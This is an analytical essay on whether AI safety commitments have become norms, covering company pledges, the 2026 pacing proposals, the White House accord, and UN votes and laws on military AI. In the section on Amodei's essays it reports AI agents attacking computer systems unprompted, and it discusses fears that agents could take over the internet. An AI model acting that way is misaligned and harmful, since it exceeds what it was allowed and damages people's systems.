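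The companies restricted publication and access but did not promise to stop looking for weaknesses. They argued that early discovery gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. With the government so closely involved, it is hard to tell how much restraint the companies would have shown on their own.

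### What breaking a promise has cost

Anthropic's most visible punishment came nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." They accuse the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organizers cited the weaker policy and said Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

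The signers included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians and several leaders of campaigns to pause AI. They also included founders of other AI companies and people who want AI built as fast as possible. A norm against abandoning safety promises would need support this broad. But some of these signers oppose the restraint that Anthropic gave up, so they are very unlikely to have signed to defend it. The statement's charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is also unfair to the February change, because Anthropic published its reasons at length.

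Anthropic sold shares to the public the next day. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81 billion, the largest such sale ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors had almost no time to respond to the statement, so the sale is a poor test of the statement's influence. But they had known about the policy change since February, and it evidently did not deter them.

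Resignations have attracted more attention. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that AI could cause human extinction, and his announcement set off a surge of public interest (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #81*). When Amodei said in a television interview that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, Coxon disagreed almost immediately, according to Soares. But Coxon's stated reason was the danger of AI in general, so his resignation is weak evidence that staff punish a company for weakening a policy. No public data show whether the February change made it harder for Anthropic to hire.

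The organizers singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company," although its rivals are in the same race and most have lower safety ratings. Campaigners can accuse a company of hypocrisy only if it has promised something, so if such accusations become the usual punishment, companies can avoid them by promising less.

### Why some limits held

| Limit | Did it depend on rivals? | Was the line clear? | Who could detect a breach? | What happened |
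|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no military use | No | Yes | Staff, reporters | Dropped in 2024 |
| Google: no weapons or abusive surveillance | No | Partly | Staff, reporters | Dropped in 2025 |
| OpenAI: fixed safeguards for risky models | Not until 2025 | Partly | Mainly OpenAI | Weakened in 2025 |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards lag | Partly, from 2024 | No | Mainly Anthropic | Mostly dropped in 2026 |
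| Anthropic: two limits on military use | No | Partly | Mainly the customer | Kept under pressure |
| No penalties on written reasoning | No | Yes | Only the developer | Unclear, because outsiders can hardly check |
| Secrecy about cryptographic attacks | No | Yes | Anyone, after publication | Kept so far |

Neither the clarity of a limit nor the visibility of breaches explains which limits held. OpenAI's military ban was among the clearest limits, yet it was the first to be dropped. Staff and reporters could watch for breaches of OpenAI's and Google's limits on military work, but both companies dropped those limits anyway.

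How much a commitment could hurt a company better explains whether the company kept it. Withholding an attack method has so far done Anthropic and OpenAI little harm. A ban on military work ruled out a large and growing market, and a pause could have made Anthropic fall behind the frontier. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon is the exception, because it risked severe government penalties, but the company could survive losing one customer and gained others.

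The limits that failed also had weak enforcement. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a standard definition of accountability, in which somebody must be able to see what an organization does, make it justify itself and impose consequences. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and considers the voluntary commitments of frontier developers the weakest in design. The US Food and Drug Administration, by comparison, can recall a medical device or withdraw its approval. Reporters and employees got OpenAI and Google to explain themselves but could not make them restore a promise.

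After the first company retreated from its pledge to pause, others did the same. The AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all done so. Stronger competition and the lack of regulation could have led each of them to this decision separately. But the conditional clauses suggest that the companies influenced each other more directly, because each developer now reserves the right to respond to what its rivals do.

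Seven cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they aren't a representative sample because kept promises are harder to observe than dropped ones. A company has to change a public document to drop a promise, but it may keep one by training a smaller model or delaying a release without telling anyone.

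## The 2026 pledges to slow AI development

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally. Over the next five months, leaders and staff at the same companies called for everyone to slow down together. They were mostly asking governments to act, although support grew so quickly that it looked like the start of a norm cascade.

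### The July statement

In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not companies alone, should make the rules.

The next month, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Society might need more time, they wrote, but nobody had the tools to slow development across the whole frontier, and every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

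The signers included people who help decide how fast their companies move, among them Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

None of the signers promised to slow down. By Jurkovich's definition, a norm needs an actor who ought to do something, and the only actor in the signers' request was the US government. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signers may have had the political situation in mind. The Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. The government had therefore already shown that it could compel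 a company to hold back a release without any norm.

The statement may have been more useful for what developers learned from it about one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Developers deciding whether to slow down have to guess how their rivals would respond. After July, they at least knew that senior people at rival companies shared their worry, but they also learned that those rivals were unlikely to slow down first. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

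### Amodei's three steps

Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and, less seriously, at other companies attacked computer systems without being asked to. In September, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew wide public attention to the dangers of AI. On September 12, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two main reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the summer's incidents had done little damage only because the agents were not yet very capable. He feared that within six to twelve months similar agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

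Campaigners had proposed a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thought it made little sense then. The models were too weak to deceive people or hack into anything, so researchers could have learned little in the extra time about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can now study these behaviors directly, and he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, rather than halting training.

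| Step | Who has to act | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators embedded in each company | Each developer | Anthropic committed to it |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Developers in democratic countries, with government help | Proposal |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States and other democracies | Proposal |

Anthropic committed to only one step, hosting embedded evaluators from an organization such as METR, and this does not slow development by itself. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They could help slow development mainly by telling rivals whether a company was keeping a promise to slow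 down. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that this information is essential. According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

Amodei warned that some forms of coordination in the second step would be "legally challenging" without government support. The obstacle is presumably competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

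Within nine hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, had endorsed the call in Amodei's essay. Rival executives rarely agree so fast, but nine hours was hardly enough time to change their companies' training plans. Hassabis's endorsement was not much of a change, since he had said in January that he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined.

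### A one-page accord

On September 29, President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 White House commitments, did not.

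The accord is one page long and sets out four layers of protection, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. In principle, each layer checks the one before it: a company sets controls on its models, its own team checks whether they work, an outsider audits them, and independent board members review the result.

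Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing," according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it and no limit on the speed of development. Because it lacks a speed limit, Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start."

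The accord had no deadlines at first, but the White House published some on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

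The dates make some breaches easy to spot, because on January 1 reporters can ask each company who its auditor is. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. As with frontier safety policies, each company also sets its own standards, so it could choose easy ones and pass.

### What Anthropic did in November

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, in which he announced several measures that Anthropic had taken without waiting for anyone else. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes the main ones:

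- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next generation of models, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to improve later ones.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse.
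- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, after moving dozens in recent months.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of the essay in which Amodei says that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security before training the next generation, and did not yet meet that standard. No accident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied by January. Delaying training until the standard is met is close to what Anthropic's original safety policy required, and more than its current policy requires. Anthropic accepted this short delay without asking its rivals to do the same, although its threshold for accepting a long one may be as high as ever.

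Amodei also proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block models that present an unacceptable risk. The law would also impose a much longer version of Anthropic's wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. He wanted to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement or understanding, while still allowing ordinary uses such as writing code to filter data.

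With a waiting period, developers would not have to agree on which research tasks count as self-improvement, because the rule would cover all research on improving future models for a fixed number of days. Somebody would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and a developer could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of them significant alone.

### How much time the measures buy

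In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much the waits would delay two milestones.

| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

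These are medians of very wide ranges. The first row assumes the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. The second generously assumes the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small model improvement, which would close the loophole described above.

The pretraining delay slows development less, though it sounds like the larger sacrifice. Lifland estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought that figure slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep using their existing models and improving their methods during the delay, so they presumably recover most of the lost time later.

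Amodei called the same delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two judgments are compatible. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, six weeks is nearly half its lead, and it could lose customers by delaying. The delay could still add little safety, because it would hardly change when the world has to deal with dangerous AI.

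### OpenAI's yardstick

OpenAI's leaders wanted to limit capabilities directly. In late November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits using a measure called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On November 30, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits would change over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up.

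Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. If it gives the correct word a probability of one in five, its perplexity is 5, so a lower number means better prediction. In general,

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) Developers could agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards were ready.

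This measure is attractive because it is a single number, which could serve as a focal point in Schelling's sense. Most descriptions of dangerous AI are too vague to serve as one.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer at the limit could use it to keep making its models more capable.

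A limit on perplexity, like the 1899 ban on gas shells, would be clear but might restrict the wrong thing. Kaplan's objection is serious enough that perplexity probably could not be the only measure. It could be one of several, but each additional measure would make the limit more complicated.

Lifland preferred to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a limit would apply before anyone built a dangerous model, but inspectors would have to count a company's chips and also find out how it was using them.

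### Too little, too much, or a way to avoid the law

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who has written about AI risk for years, thought the plans did far too little. Lifland made the same criticism in more detail, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thought a slowdown that long would require an international agreement because the United States is not that far ahead of China. He wanted American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that they were serious. Amodei had already argued that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

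They disagree mostly about how long it takes to learn to control very capable AI. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, a modest slowdown among democracies could provide much of that time. If it takes many years, neither Anthropic's six weeks nor a 90-day wait would help much. Nobody has good evidence on how long it will take, which is a reason to prefer agreements that governments can extend.

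Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to Anthropic's strategy as a whole. He argued that the "race to the top" also draws rivals into racing, and that this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's practices are inadequate. He still agreed with much of the legislation that Amodei proposed.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, attacked pacing as regulatory capture, in which companies use rules to protect themselves from competitors, and thought it would give China an advantage. The charge of capture is hard to dismiss entirely. If every developer slows down equally, those in front stay in front, and Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice their commercial advantage. But capture does not explain why Anthropic delayed its own model before any rule applied to its rivals, or why Amodei wants companies to remain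 liable for harm even when they have followed the rules.

The charge about China depends on how much time the United States can spare. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. Lifland estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay the second milestone by 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese developers did not slow down, that delay would use up roughly 30 to 80 percent of the lead. The lead would survive one such rule but might not survive a second. Amodei answers that the United States can also restrain China by other means, mainly through tighter chip controls, and that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

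Other critics see voluntary pledges as a way to avoid binding law, and the accord gives them some grounds for this. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the accord's unveiling to praise working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu described the accord as making self-regulation the government's response to a run of serious safety failures. Sacks, who objected to pacing, welcomed the accord and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

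Defenders of the accord can point out that it mentions future "laws or regulations," and that voluntary practices sometimes become law. An industry that already employs auditors also has less reason to fight a law requiring them. Amodei asked for a federal law that would leave states free to go further in most areas, and a company that wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for that. Still, signing a weak accord may make Congress feel less urgency to legislate.

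### Testing for a cascade

The order of events gives some support to the idea that the pledges were a norm cascade, in which actors adopt a norm mainly because others have. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on September 12, and 17 days later six companies signed an accord accepting outside audits. Amodei considers the steps it recommends similar to his own. But the audits are weaker than permanent evaluators with an employee's access. All six companies also signed at the president's invitation, so it is unclear whether any of them followed another.

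The companies also had other reasons to act at the same time. They had watched the same incidents, seen AI speed up their own research and heard from their staff in July. They acted under heavy pressure from employees and the White House, unlike the countries that gave women the vote after 1930. Such pressure is more typical of the stage before a tipping point.

AI developers have changed what they do much less than what they say. The clearest changes in conduct are Anthropic's delay, wait and reassignment of staff. Altman said that OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions," but Basu reported that it was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Google kept releasing models quickly. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was its fourth in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence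 with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis. On November 29, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's progress to self-improvement.

Google's frequent releases show that a company can sign the accord, and its chief executive can endorse pacing, with no visible effect on its release schedule. The releases did not break a promise, because the July statement asked for tools to slow AI and the accord does not limit releases. They are also imperfect evidence of racing, since some of the models are small and Google may have trained others before September.

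By its own account, Anthropic's restraint lost it time against close rivals and delayed some of its launches. Outsiders cannot easily tell a training run that a company held back for safety from one that was late for other reasons. The embedded evaluators could show which it was if Anthropic let them publish what they saw. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Because Anthropic had already raised its money, the news probably hurt it less than it would have a month earlier.

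The case for a cascade is weakest on punishment. Nobody has said what would happen to a signer of the accord that failed to hire an auditor, or to a developer that used a new model in its research on the first day. The government used its power to hold back a model over security concerns in the summer, but it has not threatened to use that power over a broken pledge. The staff who signed the July statement did not say they would refuse to work on a project that went too fast. Public criticism has been poorly targeted as a punishment, since the organizers of the November statement against AI racing singled out Anthropic, which announced its delay twelve days later.

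Rivals could punish a defector by speeding up again, but that would restart the race. Anthropic could easily end its 14-day wait without breaking its word, because Amodei described the wait as an experiment.

The pledges therefore look like a norm that is still emerging, with unusually powerful advocates and very little enforcement. The accord's first deadline, on December 31, is a modest test because hiring an auditor costs these companies almost nothing. If a company missed even that deadline without explanation and none of the other five complained, that would be good evidence that the companies do not regard the accord as an obligation.

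## What states have promised, voted for and enacted on AI

The White House accord binds companies, but governments have also made promises to one another about AI since 2023. Their declarations are weak evidence of a norm because a government can sign one without changing what it does, but comparing several on the same subject shows which phrases governments are no longer willing to repeat. A United Nations vote puts the same text before every government, including those that would rather not take a position. Laws are better evidence that a government is serious, though companies may obey them only to avoid fines.

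### More signatures, less about catastrophe

Governments have issued a joint statement at each of the four main AI summits.

| Summit | Signers | United States | United Kingdom | China | Severe risks in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Plan to identify thresholds for severe risk |
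| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | No | Yes | No mention of catastrophe |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes | General call for secure and trustworthy AI |

Governments came closest to a restraint norm in Seoul. Ministers there agreed to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. But the French government focused that summit on investment and wide access to AI, and the thresholds never appeared. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned against regulation that could kill a growing industry, while the British government complained that the statement did not deal properly with national security.

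The United States signed again in New Delhi, where the declaration mostly listed voluntary projects. About three times as many signed as at Bletchley, but the warning of catastrophe was gone, partly because hosts choose the subject and India wanted to discuss who benefits from AI. But the declaration forbids nothing, so no signer can violate it. By Jurkovich's definition, the signers endorsed a moral principle, not a norm.

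The United States and China have stopped endorsing declarations on military AI. Both were among the roughly 60 countries that endorsed a "call to action" in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, at a third summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China declined. The Dutch defense minister described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not.

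The United States also led a political declaration on military AI. It had 47 supporters in November 2023 and 58 a year later, with neither China nor Russia among them. Supporters agree to test their systems, keep senior officials responsible for them and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. A careful military would do these things anyway, so the declaration adds little restraint.

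### Human control over nuclear weapons

A narrower promise has had a better chance of becoming a norm. In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. Other governments could easily tell what it forbids, though a violation might be hard to prove.

Both leaders probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since few leaders want a machine to make that decision for them. But a country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has a reason to automate the decision. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, but kept people in charge of the final step. If Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the leadership, it could pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker.

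In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on a broader version, proposed by Mexico and others, which demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems. The vote was 118 in favor and 9 against, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. Yet the American, British and French governments had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

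The most likely explanation is that the resolution covers much more than the decision to launch. Command systems also detect attacks, relay messages and help with planning, and armed forces want AI for all these tasks. In March 2026 the head of American nuclear forces described AI as "now integral" to their mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The association's director, Daryl Kimball, warned that the speed of AI could weaken human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it. Japan, which abstained when a UN committee first voted on the text, said it had weighed the opportunities of AI against the risks, according to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

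Most nuclear-armed states accept that a human should give the order to use nuclear weapons, but most also reject a rule on the AI systems that inform that decision. A president could keep the 2024 promise while choosing from options that AI had prepared, in response to a warning that AI had interpreted.

Countries without nuclear weapons are still pressing nuclear-armed states to do more. On December 4, 2026, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on those states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Pressure from countries without nuclear weapons may have some effect, since it helped create the taboo on using them, but that took many years.

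### What an unwritten promise is worth

Presidents Trump and Xi have discussed AI several times in 2026. After they met in September, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel does not restrain either government, but it could help one explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. China's account called more generally for AI to remain "always under human control." Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement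 would work.

Bessent's description was not consistent either. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions," and that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. If a general ordered an attack and a drone then picked its own targets, that would break the first version of the promise but not the last. None of the three versions mentions nuclear weapons.

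Human involvement can also mean very little in practice. American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). That is about one target every minute and a half. Many officers may have shared the work of checking the targets, but an army could truthfully report human involvement even if each officer had only seconds to approve a strike.

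An unwritten promise can still have some value, as unspoken American and Soviet restraint with anti-satellite weapons did. But each of those countries could see when the other tested such a weapon, whereas no foreign government can see whether an officer thought about a target or just pressed a button. Without a written text, other governments also have no words to quote when they suspect a violation, and either side can later deny having agreed to anything. Bessent made such a denial slightly harder for the United States by calling the agreement a major achievement on television.

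*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a far more demanding agreement that takes into account the lack of trust between the United States and China. The two countries would lead a coalition that prohibits any training run using more than 10²⁴ computing operations and approves and monitors runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would track AI chips and allow clusters equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips only in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist.

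A much easier way for Trump and Xi to strengthen their agreement would be to publish one sentence together, as Biden and Xi did in 2024. They could do this at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are due to meet again. If they don't, the 2024 statement will remain the firmer promise, although it covers only nuclear weapons.

### Three years of votes on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons can find and attack a target without further human action. The UN General Assembly has voted on a resolution about them every year since 2023, first in its disarmament committee and then in full session.

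| Year | Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

In 2026, 163 countries voted in committee for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

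The small changes in the number of supporters mean almost nothing. In 2023 the resolution lost a dozen yes votes within two months, between the committee vote and the Assembly vote. In 2024 it gained five, from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Small delegations often miss votes, which alone could produce changes of this size.

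The positions of the countries most likely to build these weapons are more informative. The United States voted for the resolution in committee in 2023, as *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reported, but against it in the full Assembly in December 2025. Russia voted against it both times, and China abstained both times. India voted against it in 2023, according to the United Nations, but was not listed as opposing or abstaining in 2025, so it either voted in favor or did not vote. On the same day in 2025, the United States and Russia also opposed a resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5. China either voted for that resolution or did not vote.

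The large majority for the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons does not show that most states would support a ban, because the text only asked governments to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations." The resolution received 164 votes, five more than a resolution supporting the landmine treaty received the same day, although the landmine treaty already binds its members and no treaty on autonomous weapons exists. States evidently find it easier to vote for further talks than for a treaty that some of them have just left.

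Governments are much more divided over civilian AI. On November 25, 2026, another UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Both the United States and the European Union objected, so the vote did not simply divide countries that want rules from those that don't.

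### The Geneva talks of 2026

Most of the detailed work on autonomous weapons takes place in Geneva, where governments have discussed the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since May 2014. In *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), Human Rights Watch accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular of exploiting the convention's consensus rule to block progress.

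UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty to begin by the end of 2026. In August he and the president of the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line," according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). On September 5 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

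To reach that agreement, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours behind closed doors cutting safeguards from the draft, according to the Washington Post report retold by NV. They removed requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable," and one that humans verify targets identified by AI before an attack. Two months later Bessent announced that humans should always be involved in military decisions, which is compatible with the cuts only if involvement does not include checking targets.

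In November seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that people could view it pessimistically.

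### Why it has taken longer than landmines

The landmine campaign won a treaty within five years of its founding. Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 and is still trying to start negotiations on a treaty covering autonomous weapons. Campaigners mostly blame the consensus rule in the UN's conventional weapons talks, but sympathetic governments got around the same rule by negotiating the landmine treaty outside those talks.

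Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), about as many as had called for a landmine ban in May 1996. The 2024 resolution gave them another place to meet by setting up talks in New York that were open to all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Those talks drew 96 states, but the 2025 resolution only encouraged "further exchanges" without arranging any.

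A likely reason for keeping the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva is that the leading makers of AI weapons take part there. The participation of the United States, Russia and China is more critical than it was for landmines, because a country that gives up autonomous weapons gains no protection from a neighbor that keeps them, whereas giving up mines made a country's own citizens safer.

The campaign against autonomous weapons also has fewer victims to point to than the landmine campaign did. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in only a few places so far. Governments did ban blinding lasers before any army had used them, but armies expect autonomous weapons to be far more useful.

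An autonomous weapon is also harder to define than a mine. A drone that needs an operator's approval to attack today may need only a software update to attack without it, and it would look the same from the outside. States needed twelve years of talks to agree even on a definition.

Finally, the timing is worse for limits on autonomous weapons than it was for the landmine ban. Governments gave up mines when a large war in Europe seemed remote. Poland abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in December 2025, four months after giving notice that it was leaving the landmine treaty, and it is worried about the same neighbors in both cases.

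The consensus rule is probably the least important of these obstacles, because governments can negotiate a treaty in another forum. However, the treaty would not be useful without the countries that build the weapons. A separate treaty might still create a stigma that influences those countries even if they don't join, as the landmine ban did for a while with the United States, but the American vote in 2025 suggests this would take a long time.

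### Company practices that became law

Lawmakers have moved faster to regulate AI companies domestically. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and they may not punish staff who report such dangers. Companies had voluntarily promised some of this in Seoul.

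The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. If a developer trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk," and the developer must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by inspecting models, restricting their sale and imposing fines, as The Next Web reported. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

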